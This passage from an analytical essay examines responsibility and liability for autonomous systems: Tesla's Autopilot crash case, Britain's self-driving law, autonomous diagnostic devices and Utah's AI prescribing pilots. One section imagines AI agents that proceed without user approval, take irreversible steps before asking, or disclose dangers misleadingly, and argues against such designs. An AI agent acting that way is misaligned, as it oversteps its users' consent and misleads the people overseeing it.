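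The fund could solve much of this problem by charging more to hospitals with higher miss rates, as motor insurers do with drivers who have more accidents. It could also reclaim money from a hospital or maker that had been careless, as a British motor insurer can. But payments would have little effect on a very rich company, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out about liability in general. They also wouldn't affect a clinic that set a reckless threshold but was lucky enough to harm nobody. A regulator would need the power to act against a dangerous threshold before anyone was harmed.

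Quick payment can also leave victims without an explanation. A patient who has been paid has less reason to sue, and the insurer and the maker may settle their dispute in private. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, argues that people's demands for answers are usually worth satisfying and that exchanging reasons is valuable in itself. He is also open to someone taking responsibility even if they would otherwise be blameless.

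Vallor and Vierkant explain why such exchanges may be rare. They think holding people responsible works partly because facing the reactions of those they have harmed teaches them to act better. Software cannot learn this way, and the people behind it often have no contact with its victims. For example, the committee that chose a threshold will probably never have to face a patient whose tumour the software missed, as a radiologist might.

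People can get an explanation without a lawsuit. The NTSB published a detailed account of Uber's failures in Tempe, although it had no power to award compensation or punish anyone. A fund could require a similar account as a condition of covering a hospital. After each serious miss, the hospital would tell the patient what score the software gave her scan, what the threshold was and why the hospital chose it. Someone who took part in that decision should be there to answer her questions, even if the hospital was not at fault and intends to keep the same threshold.

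## When a car hands back control: how responsibility is split between driver and maker

If a system asks a person for help and the person does nothing, the system's maker can argue that responsibility had already passed to that person. Each of the four views needs an answer to this argument. Cars are the best test case because regulators have timed handovers to a fraction of a second, and Britain has passed a law that defines when a handover counts.

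### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. The higher levels differ in who has to watch the road and what happens when the software reaches its limits.

| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the software cannot cope | Example |
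|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver must notice and step in, with or without a warning | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | The car | The car asks the person to take over | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The car | The car brings itself to a safe stop | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | The car, wherever a person could drive | The car brings itself to a safe stop | None on sale |

Below Level 5, makers design a system only for certain conditions, such as particular types of road, weather and times of day. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. The edge of the domain works like an escalation threshold, since a human should be driving beyond it. A Level 3 or Level 4 car has to detect that edge itself, but at Level 2 the driver has to detect it, even if the car's map shows which road it is on.

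### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office with Autopilot on. He was on the phone with an airline to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. On a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

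Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Much of it counts against McGee. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he did. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He admitted that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to respond to stop signs.

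Part of the evidence against Tesla was that its software let drivers turn on Autopilot's steering function on roads like this one, even though the owner's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors had already done this with its Super Cruise system, according to the victims' lawyers. On the night of the crash, the Tesla's sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the braking.

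Autopilot also warned drivers who seemed inattentive and locked them out if they ignored the warnings, which the court papers call a strikeout. A driver could end the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the final trip. When he crashed, one more chime would have triggered another.

Those warnings make both McGee's and Tesla's conduct look worse. McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road. Tesla recorded the strikeouts, so it had evidence that its warnings weren't working on this driver, but it did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. A maker that defends itself by saying its system asks for human attention also has to care whether drivers respond.

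In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, to punish the company and deter others. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

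### Why the jury could blame both

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Bloom rejected this argument before trial because, under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each is a substantial factor. McGee's inattention was plainly one. The victims' experts testified that Autopilot's design was another, because it encouraged drivers to relax and let them do so on roads the system could not handle. McGee said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

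The link between the design and the crash is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. Bloom replied that the victims did not have to rule this out with certainty, only to show that a defect had more likely than not contributed to the crash. It seems likely that one did, since a driver who has to steer cannot search the floor for long before he leaves the road.

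*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the best case for Tesla. It says the victims faulted the car for lacking three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. None was standard in 2019, and the Chamber, a business coalition, argues that the law should not punish a company for leaving out features that ordinary buyers did not expect. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would produce false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

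This is a good argument about braking. Tesla's expert had tested three other 2019 cars, a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, to show that no car of that year would have prevented the crash, and Bloom let the jury hear about the night-time tests. The argument is much weaker for the block on unsuitable roads. Tesla had already identified unsuitable roads in the manual, so enforcing that limit would have stopped few trips that Tesla considered safe. General Motors had also shown that a maker could enforce such a limit.

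The 33% is one jury's judgement, and another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50%. It is also a poor guide to how much Tesla was morally to blame, since McGee and Tesla, like Vasquez and Uber, could each be fully to blame.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July those states' attorneys general asked the court to overturn the judgment. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal group, also asked the court to overturn it, arguing that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment when the driver bore most of the fault. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

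If the finding of fault is upheld, the court may still reduce the $200 million in punitive damages. The three states want it to cap them at three times the compensation, which could mean either Tesla's share or the victims' full losses. The punitive damages are nearly five times Tesla's share, so a cap based on that share would cut them to about $128 million. They are about one and a half times the full losses, so a cap based on those would not reduce them.

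### Systems that disengage just before a crash

Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo impact, with a visual alert but no stated reason. At 62 mph, the car travelled about 150 feet in that time. A driver who took one second to look up and react would have had about 60 feet left, less than half the distance a car needs to stop from that speed.

The timing was not unusual. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Where the regulator had video, it found that the driver could have seen the scene ahead for about eight seconds on average. The drivers therefore had time to prevent many of these crashes if they were already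 watching the road, but almost no time if they started watching only when Autopilot disengaged.

Software may give up control simply because it has reached a situation it cannot handle, so these figures do not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off in order to blame drivers. But if the law held responsible whoever was in control at impact, a maker could escape liability by programming its software to switch off whenever a crash became unavoidable. NHTSA's reporting rules avoid this problem by requiring companies to report serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact.

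A late handover, like the last-moment alarm in Uber's test car in Tempe, cannot fairly shift blame to the driver because it leaves the driver no time to act. At Level 2 the driver may still be to blame for failing to watch the road before the handover, but that failure would be just as bad if the software had never handed over control. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away, and so has done nothing wrong if the car hands over one second before a crash.

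The situation is different when the driver takes control from the software. In a fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home after its driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The software had not prompted the driver to take over.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Its rules on responsibility cover only cars the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. A car with a Level 2 system such as Autopilot would not qualify, so its driver would keep all the usual duties. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to think an unauthorised car can drive itself, an issue that came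 up in the Tesla case.

Each authorisation must list the places and circumstances in which the car can drive itself, so its operational design domain becomes part of the law. It must also name an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car drives itself safely and legally. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend or change the authorisation, and the Act also provides for fines. The Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which could cover conduct like Cruise's failure to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

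The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, they commit no offence through the way the car drives. They still have a driver's other duties, so it remains an offence to be drunk or unlicensed. They also lose this immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

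The car can end the immunity by issuing a transition demand, which tells the person to take control within a set time. Section 7 requires the government to make rules that secure five conditions, as far as is reasonably practicable:

1. Anyone who could legally be in charge of the car, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand.
2. The person has long enough to prepare and take control.
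3. The car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime.
4. The car gives another alert when the time runs out.
5. The car copes safely if the person does not take over.

Autopilot's last alert in Key Largo would have failed at least four of these conditions. It was only visual, so a driver looking at the floor could not see it. It came too late to act on, the software stopped driving at once, and nothing brought the car to a safe stop. Tesla did not have to meet the conditions, since Autopilot is a Level 2 system and the crash happened in Florida, but they help explain why that alert can add nothing to McGee's share of the blame.

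If an authorised car approaches roadworks that it cannot handle and tells the person to take over, what happens next determines whether that person can be guilty of an offence for how the car is driven.

| What happens | Can the person be guilty? |
|---|---|
| The car breaks a traffic law before the time runs out, while still driving itself | No |
| The person takes over and drives carelessly | Yes |
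| The person takes over and drives well, but cannot avoid a danger the car created | No |
| The time runs out, and the car copes as safely as the rules require but still breaks a traffic law | Yes |
| The time runs out, and the car breaks a traffic law because it fails to cope safely | No |

The third row prevents a company from escaping responsibility through a late handover. If the car drifts towards oncoming traffic and the person grabs the wheel two seconds before a crash, they are at fault only if they drove worse than a careful and competent driver could have in those two seconds. Under the last two rows, someone who ignores a demand to take over can be punished for very little. The car has to handle the situation safely without them, and if it does not, they keep their immunity. The most likely remaining offence is something like blocking a lane.

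A person who claims the immunity must show that the car was driving itself and that no valid demand had run out. This could be hard to prove because the company will hold most of the relevant records. In the Benavides case, Bloom sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist, according to Electrek. The British scheme will therefore depend on rules that make companies record and share what their cars did. Compensation is a separate matter, since the insurer pays the injured person first under the earlier 2018 Act.

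An official copy of the Act from August 2024 marks the whole chapter containing the immunity as not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and planned to introduce permits for small self-driving taxi and bus services in spring 2026. On that timetable, no British driver has yet been able to rely on section 47, and no court has tested the five conditions.

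### Mercedes and California

Mercedes-Benz said it would accept responsibility if Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, failed while the customer was using it as the manual instructed. Drive Pilot let drivers of some Mercedes cars look away from the road on certain motorways in Germany, California and Nevada. When it reached its limits, it gave the driver about ten seconds to take over, and if they did not, it stopped the car with its hazard lights on.

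The promise was useful to customers because it committed the company to a position before any crash. But a company cannot grant immunity from prosecution, and the promise might not cover an owner who had misread the manual. The promise also lasts only as long as the company sells the feature. In January 2026, the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class.

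California has had to deal with cars that have no driver to take over. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice carries no fine, but it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Like the British Act, this makes the company responsible for the driving, though the penalty is uncertain. A company with thousands of cars may learn more from a pattern of notices than from small fines.

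### Extending the scheme to software agents

In 2024, Julia Smakman and colleagues proposed classifying software agents by autonomy in a similar way, and Interface published a fuller version the next year. The scale runs from Level 1, for agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision, to Level 5, for agents that pursue open-ended goals with wide access to other systems and little human involvement. As users have less control, liability should move from them to the developers.

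The proposal is least clear in the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift to developers at Level 3, but in its main text, the user still holds most of the responsibility at that level. Many agents that work alone but ask for approval at certain points would fall at about this level, so the scale does not make clear how an approval affects who is responsible. Interface also does not specify what an agent's equivalent of a car's takeover alert should be, though the five British conditions suggest an answer.

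| A car's transition demand | An agent's request for approval |
|---|---|
| The person can perceive it | It reaches the user and stands out from routine messages |
| The person has enough time | It stays open long enough for the user to check the facts |
| The car drives safely in the meantime | The agent does nothing that depends on the answer |
| The car gives another alert at the end | The user gets a reminder before the request expires |
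| The car copes safely without a response | The agent treats silence as a refusal and leaves everything in working order |

Unlike a car, an AI agent can often wait for a person to respond. A car at 60 mph needs constant control, but a request to delete a folder can usually stay open overnight. When the agent can wait, there is no excuse for a rushed handover. If a request expires after five minutes and the agent goes ahead without an answer, the maker or whoever else chose that setting has decided to let it act alone. The user's silence shouldn't count as consent, especially if they were asleep.

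Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's customer records to a new database. At 2 a.m., after shutting down the old database and copying half the records, it finds a conflict and asks the owner what to do. Waiting until morning would keep the shop closed for hours, but guessing could lose records. The agent can't stop safely the way a car can by pulling over, and it should have asked before it shut down the old database. A maker can fairly pass a decision to the user only while the user still has an acceptable option, which for software usually means before the first step the agent can't undo.

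A user's approval of an AI agent's request should transfer responsibility only for consequences that the request disclosed or that the user should have known about. The British Act does not list this condition, but agents make it necessary. A driver who takes over can see the road, while a user may know only what the agent tells them. If the agent asks to "remove unused files" and those files include the only backup of a company's accounts, a user who agrees has approved a description that left out the danger. Approval also covers only the requested action, whereas a driver who takes over a car takes over all the driving.

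Interface hopes its scale would encourage developers to build in more control points, such as user approval for financial transactions. That could make agents safer. But if approvals keep an agent at a level where the user is liable, a developer can also protect itself by asking for approval constantly, even if the user can't give each request proper thought. The user would then become a moral crumple zone. To prevent this, a court would have to consider whether the requests gave the user real control, and ignore how many there were.

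The larger obstacle is that no government has authorised these agents. A British driver who looks away will be relying on an official finding that the car can drive itself safely. Someone who installs a coding agent has no such assurance, so Interface thinks users should keep a duty to choose and deploy agents with care. It worries that people would otherwise give risky work to the most autonomous agents, expecting to escape liability. This duty is reasonable for a company with its own engineers, but a small shop can do little more than read the maker's documentation.

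Lawmakers could borrow one part of the British scheme without setting up a full system of authorisation. They could require every agent to have a named company responsible for how it behaves when it acts alone, as every authorised car will have. One firm may supply the model, another the software that connects it to a customer's files, and a third the product the customer buys. Interface would often hold such firms jointly responsible, so that an injured person would not have to work out which of them had control. Naming one company would make seeking help or compensation easier still, because the shop owner would know which company to call, and to sue if it didn't answer.

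## Whether a regulator's approval settles the matter: medical devices that act alone

No government has authorised coding agents, but a company generally needs a regulator's permission to sell software that diagnoses patients without a doctor. If the regulator saw how often the software misses disease and allowed it anyway, the maker can argue that a public body has already decided how many missed cases are acceptable. US law accepts this argument for a small group of devices, while European law mostly rejects it.

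### Risk classes and intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as bandages, Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves. Most diagnostic AI is in Class II.

A maker usually gets a Class II device onto the market through 510(k) clearance, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A Class III device usually needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If a device is new but not high-risk, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a category for the device and writes rules, called special controls, for every product in it. The differences between these routes matter a great deal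 when someone sues, though people often call all of them "FDA approval".

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and Class III if one could cause death or irreversible harm. No central agency approves these devices. The maker hires a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government to assess devices, and then applies the CE mark, which allows it to sell the device throughout the EU.

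Both systems judge a device against its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for in the label, instructions and advertising. Intended use covers the disease, the patients and the device's role in the decision. Software that helps a radiologist read X-rays therefore has a different intended use from software that reads them alone, even if the code is identical. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a Class IIb CE mark for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

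American doctors may use a device for a purpose its maker never claimed, but the maker may not promote that use.

A device's intended use is also a first escalation threshold, because it determines, before the device analyses anything, which patients must be left to a doctor.

### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and his company, IDx, developed IDx-DR, software that looks for the disease in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route as a Class II device. It was the first device the FDA had allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

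The software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives neither result.

Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the decision in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after brief training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same people, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers had set targets in advance of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy people the software correctly clears. They could compare the software's results with the specialists'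 grades for 819 people.

| Result from IDx-DR | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was therefore 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. After adjusting for their deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%.

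The software would have told 581 people to come back in a year, and 25 of them (4.3%) had disease that called for a specialist. That share depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 24% of people had it. In a clinic where 10% did, the same software would be wrong about roughly 1.5% of the people it cleared.

The FDA knew that IDx-DR would miss about one diseased patient in eight, and it had good reasons to accept that. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination, and because the disease develops slowly, the yearly retest is another chance to catch it.

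The retest would not protect everyone, and the device's label excludes some patients, who should see a doctor instead. Clinics should not use IDx-DR on anyone who has already been diagnosed with retinopathy, has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, or has symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. They also should not use it on pregnant patients, because retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy. The software cannot apply most of these exclusions. A photograph of a retina does not show whether the patient is pregnant, for example, so clinic staff have to ask. If nobody asks and the software misses fast-moving disease, the clinic is mainly responsible, provided the maker's instructions were clear.

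### The maker's acceptance of liability

IDx took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for wrong results, although it could have argued that the FDA's decision ended its responsibility for the misses. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff and two co-authors argue that the creators of such systems should be liable for harm from a wrong diagnosis when a clinic uses the device properly and within its label. IDx also had a commercial reason to accept liability, since family doctors seldom have the skill to check a retinal diagnosis and few would buy a product that left them liable for it.

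The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted a similar policy in 2019. Under this policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. When an autonomous system for screening, diagnosis or treatment fails or misdiagnoses someone, its developers "must accept this liability" through measures such as insurance and suitable contract terms.

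Doctors benefit from this policy, and the AMA cannot impose it on a court or a company. Its reasoning still holds for IDx-DR, because a doctor who cannot interpret the photograph cannot catch the error. It is less convincing for the clinic's own errors, such as testing a patient whom the label excludes. A maker's promise may also be to the clinic and not to the patient, and it is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt and its insurance does not cover the claim.

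IDx changed its name to Digital Diagnostics in 2020 and later renamed the product LumineticsCore. The FDA cleared a competing system from Eyenuk in 2020 and another from AEYE Health in 2022. Both could rely on the category that IDx-DR had opened. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI devices, but nearly all of them assist a clinician.

### Changes after authorisation

The trial tested one version of IDx-DR, but makers often revise their software. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The special controls for IDx-DR's category also require a protocol describing what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

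Waiting for a new clearance for every change would delay improvements as well as mistakes. In December 2022 Congress gave makers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under this guidance, changes should stay within the device's intended use.

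If a maker wants its retinal software to work with a new camera, its plan could let it retrain the software and release the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed set of test photographs stays above 87%. The plan could not cover testing pregnant patients for the first time, which would need a new application.

Under a plan like this, the regulator approves a procedure and may never examine the version that harms someone. The maker can reasonably rely on the approval if it followed the procedure. But if it skipped the test, or tested the software on photographs already used to train it, the regulator never accepted the resulting risk.

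### When approval blocks a lawsuit

Most American injury claims rest on state law, which federal law can override, or "preempt". The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from setting safety requirements for devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has had to decide when an injured person's lawsuit would impose such a requirement.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after part of her pacemaker failed, and she sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The FDA had cleared the part as equivalent to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that such a review compares a device with an older one and does not establish that either is safe. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a review of this kind, compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

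*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite outcome. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. This device had premarket approval, so the FDA had examined its design and label, and the maker could not change anything affecting safety without permission. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law barred claims that the maker should have designed or labelled the catheter differently.

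Justice Scalia wrote that a jury sees the harm done by a dangerous design but not its benefits, because the patients it helped are not in court. This applies well to an escalation threshold, since a jury might meet one of the 25 patients whose disease IDx-DR missed but not the 173 whose disease it found. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients from dangerous devices and probably did not mean to take away their compensation. Both points have force, and they are compatible. A regulator may be better than a jury at choosing a threshold, but that does not justify leaving patients whose disease the device misses without compensation.

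*Riegel* still allows a patient to sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty, for example if the maker sold a version that differed from the approved one. But the patient cannot sue merely because the maker deceived the FDA, since the Court has held that punishing such deception is up to the agency. If a maker concealed cases that its device missed in order to win approval, an injured patient might therefore be unable to bring the most natural claim.

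Few AI devices have this protection. Well over 90% of those on the FDA's list reached the market through 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* is the better guide to a lawsuit about them. It is less clear whether De Novo devices such as IDx-DR are protected, because the FDA reviews their safety and the special controls apply to a specific type of device. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the FDA's detailed rules on tampon warnings blocked a claim that the warnings should have been stronger. A maker of retinal software could try the same argument about its label. It would have more trouble blocking a claim about the software's design, because the special controls require testing and training but do not prescribe how the software should classify a photograph.

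| Permission | What the maker had to show | Can a patient sue the maker over the design? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to an older device | Usually |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with special controls | Probably, but the law is less settled |
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for this particular design | Usually not, unless the maker broke a federal requirement |
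| European CE mark | Conformity with EU safety rules | Yes |

A patient who can sue still has to prove a defect, and the maker will probably argue that an expert agency reviewed the miss rate and found it tolerable. US courts differ on whether a jury may hear that a device had 510(k) clearance, since *Lohr* treats clearance as weak evidence of safety.

If federal law does block a claim against the maker because the device was approved, the patient can still sue the doctor or hospital for careless use, though neither could have changed the software. A hospital that used an approved device exactly as instructed would often have a good defence, so the patient might recover nothing.

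### Europe

A CE mark does not protect a maker in this way. The EU's Medical Device Regulation expressly preserves the right to compensation for harm from a defective device. It also requires makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk class and the company's size.

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that belonged to groups with a significantly raised risk of failure. It held that every device in such a group could count as defective, even if nobody had shown that a particular patient's device was faulty. Copies of the same software are even more alike than pacemakers are. If an update made a product miss far more disease than patients were entitled to expect, a patient could use results from other hospitals as evidence of the defect, though she would still have to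 link it to her own late diagnosis.

The new Directive 2024/2853 keeps a defence for defects caused by obeying a legal requirement, but when a notified body accepts a maker's threshold, it does not legally require the maker to use it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has allowed AI to make some decisions that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one product during a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the profession.

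The first of these prescribing pilots, which began in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, but does not allow the AI to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and a prescription database. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the renewal seems appropriate, the AI sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

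The AI must pass the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the case falls outside medical guidelines or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but does not specify them, so an outsider cannot tell how cautious the AI is meant to be.

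Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that the trial was meant to show where AI could be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions". That description fits some of the 192 drugs better than others. The list includes antidepressants, hormones and blood thinners, according to *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026). Renewing an allergy tablet by mistake is unlikely to do much harm, but a patient whose blood thinner is renewed when it should have been stopped could bleed to death.

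In the second pilot, which covers new prescriptions, AI from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah since October. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It can prescribe only products applied to the skin, and it cannot prescribe for severe acne.

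Both companies start with a doctor checking every prescription and then reduce the checking in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| AI acts alone and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | A stage covering 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| AI acts alone and a doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

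### Who answers for the prescriptions

Utah's permission does not protect either company from claims by injured patients. The Doctronic agreement preserves patients' legal remedies and describes the permission as regulatory relief, not an endorsement. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state offices involved. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) goes further by barring Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

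Doctronic has accepted responsibility much as IDx did. Its malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK, which quotes co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk". The insurance was the company's choice, since its agreement sets no minimum cover. Under its own agreement, Nolla must have sufficient financial resources, which is a vaguer assurance for a patient than an insurance policy.

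The Doctronic agreement also protects the doctor named on a prescription renewal. The state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor who relied on the AI, served only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. Without this term, the doctor could easily have become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision the AI made. The agreement does not protect the doctor from lawsuits.

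Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal, and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next stage. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that incidents up to then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring about the first 250 patients, but it is little evidence of what will happen once doctors stop checking renewals in advance.

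It is also unclear how federal law applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. Declining to intervene does not amount to approval, so neither company could rely on it to claim the protection in *Riegel*.

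### Earning a looser threshold

Staged loosening is attractive because nobody has to trust the maker's tests. The system first works on real patients while a doctor can still stop its mistakes, and it is given more independence only if it performs well. This process also reveals problems that a trial might miss, such as patients who misunderstand a question.

Harmful errors are rare, and the early stages are too small to reveal them reliably. If one decision in 500 were seriously wrong, a doctor checking Nolla's first 100 patients would have an 82% chance of seeing no such error, and one checking Doctronic's first 250 would have a 61% chance. Even a perfect record in these stages therefore doesn't rule out an error rate that most people would find worrying.

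| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Highest error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the error rate were higher than the one shown, the doctors would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing an error. An error rate of 3% may be fine for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner.

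Doctronic's numbers are weaker than they look, because its patients take so many different drugs. If 250 patients each renewed one of the 192 drugs, there would be an average of about 1.3 renewals per drug, and some drugs would probably not come up at all. Oskowitz has described a stricter test, where doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the rollout the same way. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals. This rule is much better, because success with allergy tablets is poor evidence about heart drugs, but the signed agreement requires only the 250 patients.

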